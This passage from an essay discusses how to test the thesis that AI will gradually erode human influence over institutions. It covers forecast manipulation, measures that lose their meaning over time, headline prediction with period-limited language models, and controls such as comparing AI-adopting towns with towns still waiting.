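People can also manipulate forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asks what would happen if a hundred partisans joined Metaculus and gave the gloomiest possible answers. Metaculus replied that it has good security and that medians resist such attacks better than averages do. Astral Codex Ten would still like some of the same questions to appear on betting markets, where anyone who distorts a price gives others a chance to profit by betting against the distortion.

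### Signs that come too late or stop meaning anything

If the frightening phase comes as late as Duvenaud expects, people will no longer be able to act on the clearest evidence when it arrives. Registering predictions won't bring the evidence sooner, but it requires believers to say when they expect it. A believer who expects nothing measurable before 2040 should give the towns a low chance of reaching the threshold in 2032. That position is consistent, but someone who holds it can't later cite an early drop in responsiveness as something the theory predicted.

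Forecasts might give an earlier warning than events. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a rise from 10% to 50% in the estimated chance of a cancelled election is alarming even though nobody has cancelled one yet. A government could reasonably act on such a rise, but the rise isn't evidence for the theory behind the forecasts. It reflects forecasters' beliefs, which may come from reading the theory.

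Measures can also lose their meaning as society changes. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the fraction of people in work might not be the right measure. If people lived well on income from shares, low employment would be weak evidence about their influence. The share of popular content that people create is meaningful only while creators can tell which parts of a song or film came from AI. AI 2027 had a milder form of this problem. It contained no predictions for several benchmarks that the AI Futures Project now considers important, because they didn't exist when it was written.

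One remedy is to measure something that will still matter if jobs and technologies change, such as who prevails in a disagreement. Another is to use both the old and new measures for a few years before switching. If responsiveness falls on the old measure and holds steady on the new one, researchers will see the discrepancy while they can still investigate it. Both sides should also write down in advance what would justify a switch, because otherwise the losing side could claim that the measure is out of date.

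Duvenaud is working on a more unusual remedy with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT. They want to train a language model only on text written up to about 1930 and see how much probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. They could improve the method until it worked on past headlines, then apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 to predict headlines for 2035. Headlines can describe changes that nobody thought to put in a table of indicators. But a method that works for the 1930s may fail in a period when machines take over most work, because the historical record contains nothing similar.

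### Separating AI from other causes

Other causes of lost influence, such as a new national law, should affect both groups of towns about equally, so the lottery in the model entry controls for them fairly well. Governments rarely hold lotteries, but they often introduce new systems in stages, for example because installers are scarce. If the order has nothing to do with how well a town is run, researchers can use the towns still waiting as a comparison group.

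This works less well for the larger thesis. If losses of influence spread from one societal system to another, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the waiting towns are also affected by AI. Their residents work for companies that use it, read what it writes and live under the same national government. Responsiveness might fall from 40% to 25% in both groups, and the judges would correctly report that the AI towns hadn't reached the threshold. The believer would lose the entry even though people in both groups had lost influence.

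Researchers could compare whole countries instead. The believer could register a second entry predicting that influence will fall more in countries where AI does more of the work. This would be a weaker test than the comparison of towns, because AI adoption won't be assigned at random, and countries that adopt it quickly may differ in ways that also affect how far governments listen. The effects easiest to attribute to AI are therefore local, while the thesis is mostly about effects that spread through a whole society.
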